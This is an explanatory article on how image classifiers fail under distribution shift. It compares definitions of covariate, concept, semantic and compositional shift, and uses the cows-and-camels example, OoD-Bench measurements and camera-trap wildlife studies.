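# How image classifiers fail on new combinations of objects and scenes: concept shift and covariate shift

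## What covariate shift and concept shift mean for images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train it on a large set of pictures with known labels, gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that its answers match those labels as often as possible. The pictures it receives in use can differ from the training pictures in more than one way. A photograph of a cow in a meadow, taken at dusk with a cheap camera, might show an ordinary scene with poor image quality, such as coloured speckle over the whole frame. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a cow on a beach might combine two things that never appeared together in training, even though the training set may include thousands of cows and thousands of beaches.

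A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data. Two kinds, covariate shift and concept shift, appear in much of the literature, but authors define them differently. Some use covariate shift roughly for changes like speckle and concept shift for changes like a beach background. Others use the terms in other ways, and under the original statistical definitions the speckled photograph and the beach photograph can both be examples of the same kind of shift.

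*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) popularized the example of a cow on a beach through a thought experiment. In the training set, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these images fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has reduced its training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The example is hypothetical, so experiments are needed to find out whether real classifiers fail this way, and how badly.

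### The definitions from statistics

By 2012, researchers had no agreed vocabulary for a mismatch between training and test data. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the names in use, among them "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and found that authors also disagreed about what individual terms meant. Several took covariate shift to mean that the link between input and label stays fixed, but an earlier paper by Cieslak and Chawla had defined it as a change in that link.

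Their definitions need a little notation. Call the input x (for an image, all its pixels) and the label y. Write P for probabilities in the training data and Q for probabilities in the test data. Dataset shift, their general term, means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes: P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). One can split that joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

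Here P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) describes what the inputs within one class look like. Both splits hold for any data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit-card fraud, a customer's behaviour (the input) determines whether the label is "fraud". In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the input). They then define the shifts as follows.

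- Covariate shift: P(y|x) = Q(y|x), while P(x) ≠ Q(x). It exists only in problems where the input determines the label.
- Prior probability shift: P(x|y) = Q(x|y), while P(y) ≠ Q(y). It exists only where the label determines the input.
- Concept shift where the input determines the label: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), while P(x) = Q(x).
- Concept shift where the label determines the input: P(x|y) ≠ Q(x|y), while P(y) = Q(y).

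Their example uses a single number as the input. In training, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the label is almost certainly 1 above zero and 0 below it. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1 but the rule stays the same. Under concept shift, the clusters stay where they are but the rule changes, so that inputs between −2 and 2 now have label 1. The clusters and the rule can also change at once, a case the authors considered rare and impossible to solve.

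*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives an example of prior probability shift. A program trains on handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then has to read handwritten binary numbers. The 0s and 1s look the same as in training, but the other eight digits never occur.

The same change in a set of images can be described as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on whether the label is thought to cause the input or the reverse. A cow in front of a lens produces a certain pattern of pixels, so the label determines the input. But the labels in a dataset often come from people who look at finished pictures and type "cow", in which case the input determines the label. Both accounts can be true of the same dataset. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the input causes the label. Its example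 is a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. Someone who assumes that the label causes the input could describe this example as concept shift, because cats look different in the cartoons, while the share of cats need not have changed.

### How computer vision changed the words

Taken literally, concept shift in its input-to-label form hardly ever happens to photographs, because the same pictures would have to appear in training and in testing with different correct labels. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) noticed this in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* and loosened one condition of the 2012 definitions. The distribution of images need only stay approximately equal, in the sense that superficial, low-level statistics may carry over. Covariate shift then becomes a change of style, such as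 added noise or a cartoon rendering, and concept shift becomes a change of meaning, such as cats in place of dogs.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the shifts with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 are covariate shift. CIFAR-100, with photographs of similar style but other classes, is concept shift. SVHN, a set of house numbers, is both. CIFAR-100 fits the loosened condition only if one compares grain and colour and ignores what the photographs show, because they are "approximately" the same images in style but show a hundred other kinds of object. Tian and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a detector with a separate score for each kind of shift. They derived both scores from the last layer of a network, which represents an image as a vector. The vector's length gives the covariate score, and its angles to the directions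 of the classes give the concept score.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the older sense of concept shift, a change in the probability of the label given the input, and illustrates it with two classes merging into one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the definition of a label changing as new knowledge arrives, which moves the boundary between classes. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that if only the meaning of the labels changes, the stream of images can look exactly as before, and no test on unlabelled images will reveal the change. A cow on a beach, by contrast, looks unusual even without a label.

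Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, mostly say "semantic shift" where Tian and colleagues say "concept shift", and they mean new classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) divides distribution shift into semantic shift, in this sense, and covariate shift, which includes changes of style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define semantic shift strictly, so that the training and test labels have no class in common. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, prefer "new-class shift" and give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from training is still an ape, so the shift preserves the label, but a meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class. By this definition, the cow on the beach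 is not a semantic shift, because "cow" is one of the training classes.

Papers agree less on the formula for semantic shift than on examples of it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write it as a change in the label given the image, with the distribution of images fixed. This is the same formula as the input-to-label version of concept shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes it as a change in the frequencies of the labels. Under that formula, an increase in cows from a tenth of the photographs to half would count as semantic shift, even though no new class has appeared.

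*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift by coarse and fine detail instead. Semantic shift changes the distribution of an image's coarse content, which survives blurring, while covariate shift changes the fine detail that accompanies it. Swapping a meadow for a beach replaces large patches of green with large patches of beige, which would still be visible after blurring, so by this definition the beach cow is closer to semantic shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that computer vision often treats a change of concept and a change in semantics as the same thing.

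Even with an agreed formula, someone has to decide what counts as content. ImageNet, used in many of these experiments, files photographs under the nouns of WordNet, a database of word meanings. The large version, ImageNet-21K, has roughly 21,000 categories, and the standard benchmark, ImageNet-1K, uses 1,000 of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that ImageNet-21K includes "beach" and "snow" as labels, although other datasets treat them as background. Yang and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about classes. A model that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles can also be described as telling animals from vehicles, so a cat is either a new class or an unfamiliar-looking animal, depending on the description.

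Such choices affect what a benchmark measures. *ImageNet-OOD* tested nine detection methods on 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes, chosen to stay close to ImageNet-1K in style. The newer methods reacted more strongly to changes in style than to new classes, and they were little better than a simple baseline at spotting new classes.

Unusual backgrounds tend to be classified as covariate shift. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) mention objects on backgrounds they rarely appear with alongside small perturbations of an image. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) also classifies Waterbirds as covariate shift. This dataset combines birds with land or water backgrounds and changes the pairing between training and testing. The classification is formally defensible because a waterbird over land is still a waterbird, but it puts small perturbations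 and unusual backgrounds under the same term.

A third use of "concept shift" takes the word "concept" in its everyday sense. Cow and beach are both concepts, and a picture of a cow on a beach combines them in a way that the training set did not. This is more precisely called compositional shift, and it should be defined separately.

### A thousand cows and camels

The overlap between the terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift" is easier to see with counts. Suppose we train a classifier on 1,000 photographs and test it on another 1,000 with the backgrounds reversed.

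| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 25 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 475 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 25 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 475 |

If the input is the whole picture, a photograph of a cow has the same label whatever the animal stands on, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). The frequency of each kind of picture changes, with cows on sand rising from 25 in 1,000 pictures to 475 in 1,000. This is covariate shift by the 2012 definition.

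The same photographs also show concept shift, in the version where the label determines the input. Half the photographs in each set show cows, so P(y) = Q(y), but the share of cow photographs taken on sand rises from 5% to 95%, so P(x|y) ≠ Q(x|y). Here the concept shift follows from the covariate shift. Bayes' rule gives P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y), so if P(y|x) and P(y) stay fixed while P(x) changes, P(x|y) must change too.

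González and colleagues call this pattern "global pure covariate shift", and their example is a partially damaged sensor or a camera whose lighting changes. The speckled cow and the beach cow therefore satisfy the same equations, so P(x) and P(y|x) do not distinguish them.

Telling covariate shift and concept shift apart requires breaking the picture into factors, meaning aspects that can vary separately, such as the animal and the background. In both the training and test sets, half of the photographs show grass and half show sand, while half show cows and half show camels. Only the pairing of animal and background changes, with cows in 95% of the grass photographs in training and 5% in testing. For a model that uses only the background, this is concept shift in the strictest, input-to-label sense, because the inputs are the same as before but the correct labels are different.

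Such a model labels animals on grass "cow" and animals on sand "camel". It gets 950 of the 1,000 training photographs right (95%), but only 50 of the 1,000 test photographs (5%). Random guessing would score about 50%. A model that reliably uses the animal's shape scores the same on both sets.

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a pairing common in training that predicts the label without defining it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They propose looking for such correlations by keeping data from different circumstances separate. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures and 90% of those from another do, the difference shows that the background is unreliable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries. Developers usually destroy this evidence by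 shuffling all their pictures together before setting some aside for testing. The held-out pictures then have the same 95% pairing, so the background rule scores 95% on them too.

Training does not by itself favour shape. It favours a background rule that is right 95% of the time over a half-learned shape rule that is right 90% of the time. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels example into a synthetic test of this problem, with numbers in place of pictures. The animal appears with its usual background 95% of the time in one environment, and 97% and 99% of the time in two others. The numbers representing the animal are also scaled to a hundredth of those representing the background, so the misleading signal is much larger.

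*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures the influence of the background by dividing how common an attribute is within a class by how common it is overall. The paper's formula also accounts for the features that define the object. If we leave those aside, grass has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for cows in the training photographs, which raises the probability of "cow" from 0.5 to 0.95. In the test photographs the ratio is 0.1, so the same grass should lower the probability to 0.05.

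### When a combination is missing altogether

In that training set, 25 cows stand on sand, and a model could in principle learn from them that sand does not rule out a cow. If those 25 cows were moved to grass, the training set would have no cows on sand.

| Training photographs | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 | 0 |
| Camel | 25 | 475 |

A table like this, with one factor along each side, is called a combination grid. Each cell is one combination of the two factors. In compositional shift, test images fall into cells that have no training images, although every row and column involved has training images in other cells.

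*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) states this as two conditions. First, the pictures within any one cell, such as cows on sand, follow the same distribution in training and testing. Second, the test set includes cells that are missing from training, but every value of every factor appears in training. The paper's running example is Waterbirds with one of its four groups removed, so that the model trains on waterbirds over water and landbirds over both backgrounds, and then has to recognise waterbirds over land. The usual Waterbirds task is milder because even its smallest group appears in training, with 56 of the 4,795 pictures by the count in *Change is Hard*.

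Compositional shift differs from mere novelty in that every part of the test image is familiar from training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) trains a model on pictures with two slots for small figures. Every figure appears in each slot, but always next to the same partner. The model reproduces its training distribution almost perfectly but fails on other pairs. A failure on a new figure would not show whether the model can recombine familiar ones. Likewise, a cow on snow is a compositional shift only if the training set contains snow.

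*A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) gives the example of a purple cauliflower, which a model may fail to recognise if it was trained only on white ones. The second factor here is colour instead of background, but the grid works the same way. The paper assumes, much as Mahajan and colleagues do, that each combination of object and attribute produces the same sort of images in training and in testing. This assumption makes the mathematics possible, but real photographs may not satisfy it.

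Empty cells are unavoidable once there are more than a few factors. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, labels each face for 40 yes-or-no attributes. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) points out that covering every combination would take over a trillion samples (2^40, or about 1.1 trillion). The commonly used training set has 162,770 pictures, which would fill only about one cell in 6.8 million even if no two shared a cell. Most of the empty cells are combinations that nobody will ever test, and some are impossible. But no realistic effort at collecting pictures will fill all the others, so a classifier has to get some combinations right without examples.

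If a model has to predict the animal and the background together, ordinary training gives a probability of zero to any combination missing from the training data. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a corrected classifier can recover some of these combinations under an assumption called additive energy. It means that the logarithm of an image's probability within a cell is a sum of separate terms, one for the animal and one for the background, plus a constant for that cell.

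Covariate shift requires the label probabilities in training, P(y|x), and in testing, Q(y|x), to agree on the test pictures. If pictures of cows on sand have zero probability in training, P(y|x) has no definite value for them, so the two can't be compared. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that an average over such pictures can take any value, which makes the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined whenever test data fall outside the range of the training data. Calling cows on sand a covariate shift is therefore a claim about what people mean by "cow", and it can't be confirmed or refuted from the training set.

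Chen and Xia's remedy is to match test pictures with nearby training pictures, through a technique called entropic optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest overall matching. Covariate shift becomes the total distance across the matched pairs, plus a small term that keeps the matching unique. Concept shift becomes the average difference between the labels within a pair. From this they derive a limit on the error in testing:

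test error ≤ training error + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift

The factor A grows with how sharply the model's output can change between similar pictures, and B depends on how the developers score mistakes.

The amount of concept shift depends on which images count as close together. Suppose the training set is the grid with its empty cell, the test set has reversed backgrounds, and we ignore the small extra term. If changing the background moves an image a shorter distance than changing the animal, the matching with the smallest total distance pairs every cow with a cow and every camel with a camel, and concept shift is zero. If changing the animal moves it a shorter distance, that matching joins a cow to a camel in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and concept shift is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Xia apply their measure to the internal features of networks as well as to raw data, so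 the same test set can be mainly covariate shift for a network whose features stress shape and mainly concept shift for one whose features stress background. This seems a better description than either name alone, though it makes the kind of shift depend on the model as well as the data. In their experiments, the estimated limit followed the actual error well on coloured handwritten digits. On PACS, an object-recognition task with changes of style, the limit was looser but moved in the same direction as the error.

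A measure that detects only missing regions has the opposite weakness. Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the fraction of the test distribution's range that lies outside the training distribution's range. With 25 cows on sand in training, every cell has some pictures, so the intensity is zero, but the background rule's accuracy still falls to 5%. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge that their definition does not account for how densely the data fill the range. Other researchers use separate quantities for features that are absent from training (diversity shift) and for changed links between features and labels (correlation shift).

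### Noise, renditions and sketches

The best-known tests of the speckled-cow kind are variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary test photographs at five strengths. ImageNet-R collects renditions of ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons and sculptures, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues use all three as examples of covariate shift. They are meant to test a narrower category, appearance shift, in which visual statistics such as noise, style or lighting change but the objects and their pairings with scenes do not.

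ImageNet-C comes closest to that ideal. Each corrupted picture is a copy of a clean one, so a cow on grass stays a cow on grass and the counts in the combination grid do not change. If accuracy falls, the corruption is responsible. ImageNet-Sketch is a less pure case. Someone who draws a cow often leaves the paper around it blank, so the drawing removes the meadow as well as the animal's colour and texture. A classifier that relied on grass would do badly on such drawings, and you could not tell from its score alone whether the pencil lines or the missing grass had caused the errors.

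New combinations of objects and scenes also tend to change how the images look. Photographs of cows on beaches are likely to differ from photographs of cows in meadows in brightness, the colour of reflected light and the camera's distance from the animal. Pasting a cow from a meadow onto a picture of a beach avoids some of these differences but leaves mismatched edges and shadows. *Change is Hard* notes that real datasets often combine several kinds of shift, and lists three for Waterbirds: a spurious correlation, an imbalance between backgrounds and an imbalance between classes. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with tests for new classes. One common test compares ImageNet with Places, a collection of scenes, which changes both the classes and the look of the pictures.

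Whether a shift is compositional or an appearance shift also depends on which factors we count and what the training set contains. Style can be one of those factors. If a training set has photographs of cows and camels but drawings only of camels, a drawing of a cow is a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, so it counts as a compositional shift. If the training set has no drawings at all, the style itself is new, and the drawing is an appearance shift.

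For some of the most widely studied models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly which images were used in training. One example is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, which learn from pictures and their captions instead of from a fixed list of labels. The original models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training moves each picture's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. To classify a picture, a user writes out the candidate labels, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and the model picks the text whose numbers are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples for the task.

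CLIP's training captions may well have mentioned cows many thousands of times. Semantic shift loses much of its meaning for such a model, since anyone can add a class by typing its name. Compositional shift is still meaningful but harder to verify, because OpenAI did not publish the 400 million training images. A researcher who shows CLIP a cow on a beach knows that the combination is rare in the world, but not whether the training images included it.

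## Animals photographed in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses three photographs of cows to illustrate the problem of unfamiliar surroundings. ClarifAI.com, a commercial image-tagging service, labelled the photographs and gave each label a confidence between 0 and 1. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. For a third picture, also by the water, the top five included "mammal", at 0.96, but not "cow".

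So a real classifier had failed on a cow at the beach a year before Arjovsky and colleagues published their thought experiment. But three chosen pictures can't show how common such failures are, and without ClarifAI's training images, we can't tell whether they included few cows on beaches or none. Beery and colleagues used photos from wildlife cameras to measure the effect of new surroundings.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

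A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place and that movement or body heat triggers. Camera traps suit this kind of experiment because each camera's background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues picked 20 locations at random in the American Southwest from a collection of 243,187 images taken at 140 locations. These 20 locations supplied 57,868 images in 15 classes, such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Because they were all in one region, the animals were much the same from camera to camera while the surroundings differed.

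Beery and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, setting aside a small share for validation (deciding when to stop training). They tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations, and used one more location for validation. There were 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones. Alternating days made the test at familiar locations easier. When they split the pictures at a single date instead, seasonal changes in vegetation and species added to the difficulty.

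The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network of the time, which had already learned from ImageNet.

| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, with empty frames as a class | 20.83% | 41.08% |
| Whole image, animals only | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, counting the best frame of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% |

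The error roughly doubled at new locations in every version. Leaving out the empty frames made little difference, so the increase did not come from having to decide whether an animal was present.

Cropping each image to a box around the animal removed most of the scenery and cut the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11. Cropping also more than halved the error at familiar locations, probably by making small animals larger, so the change in the gap doesn't measure the background's influence alone. The cropped images still differ by location, because some of the vegetation stays in the box, and some cameras use infrared light while others use a white flash. A few of the published mistakes seem to have little to do with scenery. In one burst, the classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames, and in another it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose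 "raccoon". The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think the mix is unlikely to explain the gap.

The ability to find an animal transferred to new locations much better than the ability to name it. Beery and colleagues trained two versions of Faster R-CNN, a program that draws boxes around objects, and scored them by mean average precision, which rewards finding all the animals without drawing false boxes. On single frames, the scores fell from about 77 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones. When the researchers scored each burst of frames by its most confident box, the scores fell by less than one point, from about 85 to 84 for one version and from about 86 to 85 for the other.

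Beery and colleagues plotted the error for each class against its number of training examples and fitted lines through the points. Error tended to be lower for classes with more examples, but the lines suggest that matching the error reached with 500 examples at familiar locations takes 10,000 examples at new ones, or twenty times as many. This figure is rough, because the lines explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes. It also comes from comparing rare animals with common ones, which may differ in how hard they are to recognise, and not from training one classifier on twenty times more images.

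### A new background or a new pairing

Each camera had its own mix of species. If coyotes dominated the pictures from one camera, a classifier could learn to predict "coyote" whenever it saw the rocks in that camera's view. At a new location, it can't use that shortcut, but nothing in the scene systematically favors the wrong animal. If the training set contains beaches, though, a beach behind a cow does favor another label. In a combination grid, a new location is a new column, while the cow on a beach falls into an existing column, in a cell with few training images or none. The camera-trap error rates therefore don't measure the failure that the cow pictures illustrate, which involves a rare or unseen pairing of a familiar animal and a familiar scene.

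Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on this difference. They start from features of an image, such as the shape of the animal or the kind of background. Features that determine the label occur in both training and testing, and their link with the label is the same in both. Every other feature breaks at least one of these conditions. Let z stand for a value of such a feature, S for the values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T for the values that occur in both but with a different link to the label. With P for training and Q for testing as before, and assuming that each label is equally common in both, the two quantities are:

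diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |P(z) − Q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(P(z) Q(z)) × Σ_y |P(y|z) − Q(y|z)| dz

The integrals are over all values of z, and they become sums when z is one of a handful of separate backgrounds. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

In the cow and camel example with reversed backgrounds, z is either grass or sand, and each appears in half the pictures of both sets, so the square root is 0.5. On grass, the probability of "cow" falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and that of "camel" rises by the same amount, for a total change of 1.8. On sand, the changes are reversed and the total is also 1.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 0.9. The diversity shift is 0 because both backgrounds appear in both sets.

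If every test picture shows snow, which never appears in training, the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1, with one term each for grass, sand and snow. The correlation shift is 0 because the two sets have no background in common.

Diversity shift is the average of two shares: the share of training pictures whose background is missing from the test set, and the share of test pictures whose background is missing from the training set. If only half the test pictures showed snow and the rest showed grass or sand, diversity shift would be (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

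These numbers are almost the same whether a combination is rare in training or missing from it. If all 500 training cows stand on grass, as in the grid with an empty cell, and the test set has the same reversed backgrounds, the correlation shift is 0.93 instead of 0.90. The diversity shift is still 0 because grass and sand both occur in both sets. In this scheme, compositional shift is a strong case of correlation shift.

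*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift to tabular data. It calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift, but reversed backgrounds, which are pure correlation shift, can also count as covariate shift.

### Where the camera traps and NICO fall

For real photographs, nobody has a list of the relevant features and their frequencies. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to predict whether a picture comes from the training set or the test set. The network reduces each picture to eight numbers, then takes the picture's label as an additional input. In the example with reversed backgrounds, sand alone doesn't help distinguish the two sets, but a picture with sand and the label "cow" has a 95% probability of coming from the test set. Extracting the background therefore improves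 the network's predictions.

The method then estimates how densely each dataset fills the space of these eight numbers. Regions where one dataset has practically no pictures count towards diversity shift. In regions where both datasets have pictures, the difference between their label frequencies counts towards correlation shift.

Ye and colleagues used a smaller version of the camera-trap data, with 24,788 images from four locations, and held out each location in turn. They estimated a diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0.00. For NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in varied contexts, the estimated correlation shift (0.24) was larger than the estimated diversity shift (0.11).

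Classifiers may have used the link between backgrounds and species even though the camera traps have a correlation shift of zero. The formulas imply that the two shifts can't add up to more than 1, so a diversity shift of 0.92 leaves at most 0.08 for correlation shift. A classifier may have learned a spurious correlation at the training locations that the test neither confirms nor reverses. This helps explain why papers describe the same kind of test differently. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a larger camera-trap test, mentions spurious correlations between backgrounds and species as something for new methods to avoid. *Spawrious* (2023) describes DomainBed, the suite from which Ye and colleagues took their four locations, as a test of new domains and not of spurious correlations, except for one dataset of coloured digits.

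For NICO, Ye and colleagues used four contexts and two labels, "animal" and "vehicle". In training, most animals appear in forests and on grass, and most vehicles on snow and beaches. The test set reverses this. A rule that used only the context would correctly classify 3,160 of 3,280 training pictures (96%) but only 40 of 400 test pictures (10%). Putting these counts into the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86, more than three times the estimate of 0.24.

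The method did better on handwritten digits coloured red and green. When the link between colour and class changed from 0.1 to 0.9, the method gave an estimate of 0.67, while the formula gives 0.8 if 0.1 and 0.9 are read as probabilities. The method likely did better on the digits because colour is easy to extract, whereas the network has to learn what a beach looks like from a few thousand varied photographs. So the estimates are probably more reliable for sorting datasets into the right group than for measuring the size of a shift.

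The measured shifts also depend on what the eight numbers capture. If they described the animal as well as the background, "cow on sand" would be a separate feature with the same label in both datasets. Both shifts would then be zero for reversed backgrounds, even though a classifier that relied on the background would still fail. If the training set had no cows on sand, the same features would give a diversity shift of 0.24 and no correlation shift. Ye and colleagues argue that sufficiently wide networks converge on the same features, and networks of different sizes did give broadly similar results on the coloured digits. But on PACS, the dataset with changes of style, one larger network produced a diversity shift of 2.68 in one run, above the theoretical maximum of 1.

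The cut-offs for "practically no pictures" are also a matter of choice, and regions that fall between the two cut-offs count towards neither shift. Surprisingly, ImageNet-V2, a second test set for ImageNet that looks almost the same as the first, had a correlation shift of 0.49, about as much as the coloured digits. Part of this may be noise, since ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class.

### Training methods on both kinds of shift

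Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training pictures, with 15 existing methods designed for shifted data. They used four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. Ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy on the diversity group and 63.1% on the correlation group. No method was consistently better than ordinary training on both groups.

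The table shows some of the methods. Representation self-challenging (RSC) suppresses the features a network relies on most. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features whose link with the label is the same in every training environment. VREx penalises differences in error between environments, and GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error.

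| Accuracy (%) | Camera traps | NICO | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.6 | 72.1 | 87.2 | 29.9 |
| RSC | 43.6 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 28.6 |
| IRM | 42.0 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 60.2 |
| VREx | 40.7 | 71.5 | 87.3 | 56.3 |
| GroupDRO | 36.8 | 71.0 | 87.5 | 32.5 |

On the camera traps, RSC was the only one of the 15 methods to beat ordinary training, by one point. On the correlation group, IRM averaged 73.0%, ten points more than ordinary training, but all of that advantage came from the coloured digits. On CelebA and NICO together, IRM averaged 79.4% and ordinary training 79.7%. For the digits and CelebA, Ye and colleagues used pictures from the test distribution to help choose between trained models. A developer facing an unknown shift would not have such pictures.

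The ranking of methods also deserves some caution. Ye and colleagues gave a method a point for each dataset where it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error. On PACS that error rounded to zero, so 81.6% counted as an improvement on 81.5%.

The digits pull down the average on the correlation group, and the datasets differ in their classes and in how hard their pictures are to begin with, so the lower average does not mean that new pairings are harder than new places. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not measure difficulty. On NICO, the network with ordinary training did not learn a pure background rule, because it scored 72.1% and such a rule would have scored 10%. It had to learn from scratch, since NICO overlaps too much with ImageNet for a pretrained network to be a fair test.

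### Wildlife recognition since then

Later tests use many more cameras. iWildCam, the one in *WILDS*, has 203,029 images in 182 classes from 323 cameras in several countries. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), 243 of the cameras supply the training images and 48 others supply the test images for new locations. The larger scale brings noise, since many classes have ten or fewer test images and some labels are wrong because they describe a whole burst of frames rather than the single frame.

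Because detection transfers to new places better than identification, current systems first run a general animal detector and then classify only the cropped image of the animal. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) treats detection as broadly transferable and identification as specific to a region, but still lists new locations as a persistent difficulty.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) adapts DeepFaune, an open French classifier, to 28 classes of British wildlife. On held-out crops from the training archive, the adapted classifier reached a macro-F1 score of 0.99 (an average over species that penalises both missed and false identifications). On 1,850 images from contributors who had no pictures in the archive, it got about 90% right. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second test also includes empty frames and mistakes by the detector.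 On a larger set of 20,212 images, some of which may come from the same cameras as the training data, the newer of two versions scored 90.6%, and nearly half its errors were empty frames in which the detector had wrongly marked an animal. The drop is still much smaller than in an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues, cited by Fergus, in which the best network fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

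With 4,270 training crops, Fergus's classifier reached 88.7% accuracy on the larger set, and with ten times as many it reached 87.9%. This seems to contradict Beery and colleagues' twentyfold estimate, but the classifier's pretraining was far broader than Inception-v3's. A random tenth of the crops probably covers most of the same sites, so the extra pictures may have added little variety.

A new region can be harder for a classifier than a new camera placement. For *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 animal crops, mostly infrared pictures taken at night, from three regions of Japan. They tested classifiers on each region after training them on the other two. All four combinations of network and training did worst on Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 percentage points below their average on the other two regions. One combination, a fully retrained network, scored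 72.5% on Wakayama. The same kind of network scored between 78% and 98% when tested on single camera placements held out within Wakayama instead.

Background can't be the whole explanation, since the images are crops. The regions also have different mixes of animals: raccoon dogs are the most common in one, and deer and wild boar in Wakayama. A classifier trained without the Wakayama images labelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs "sika deer" with a confidence of 0.97 or more. The formulas in *OoD-Bench* don't cover changes in how common each animal is, because they assume that each label is equally common in both datasets.

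GroupDRO and another specialised method, SWAD, scored 71.0% and 72.8% on Wakayama, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training, consistent with Ye and colleagues' findings. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and that better networks can't remove it. But in their own experiments, replacing the features of BioCLIP, a model trained on biological images and text, with those of the general-purpose DINOv2 raised accuracy on Wakayama from 59.3% to 80.3%, although accuracy also rose in the other regions. *WildIng* (2026) adds text descriptions to the images, on the grounds that a description of a species stays the same from one region to the next.

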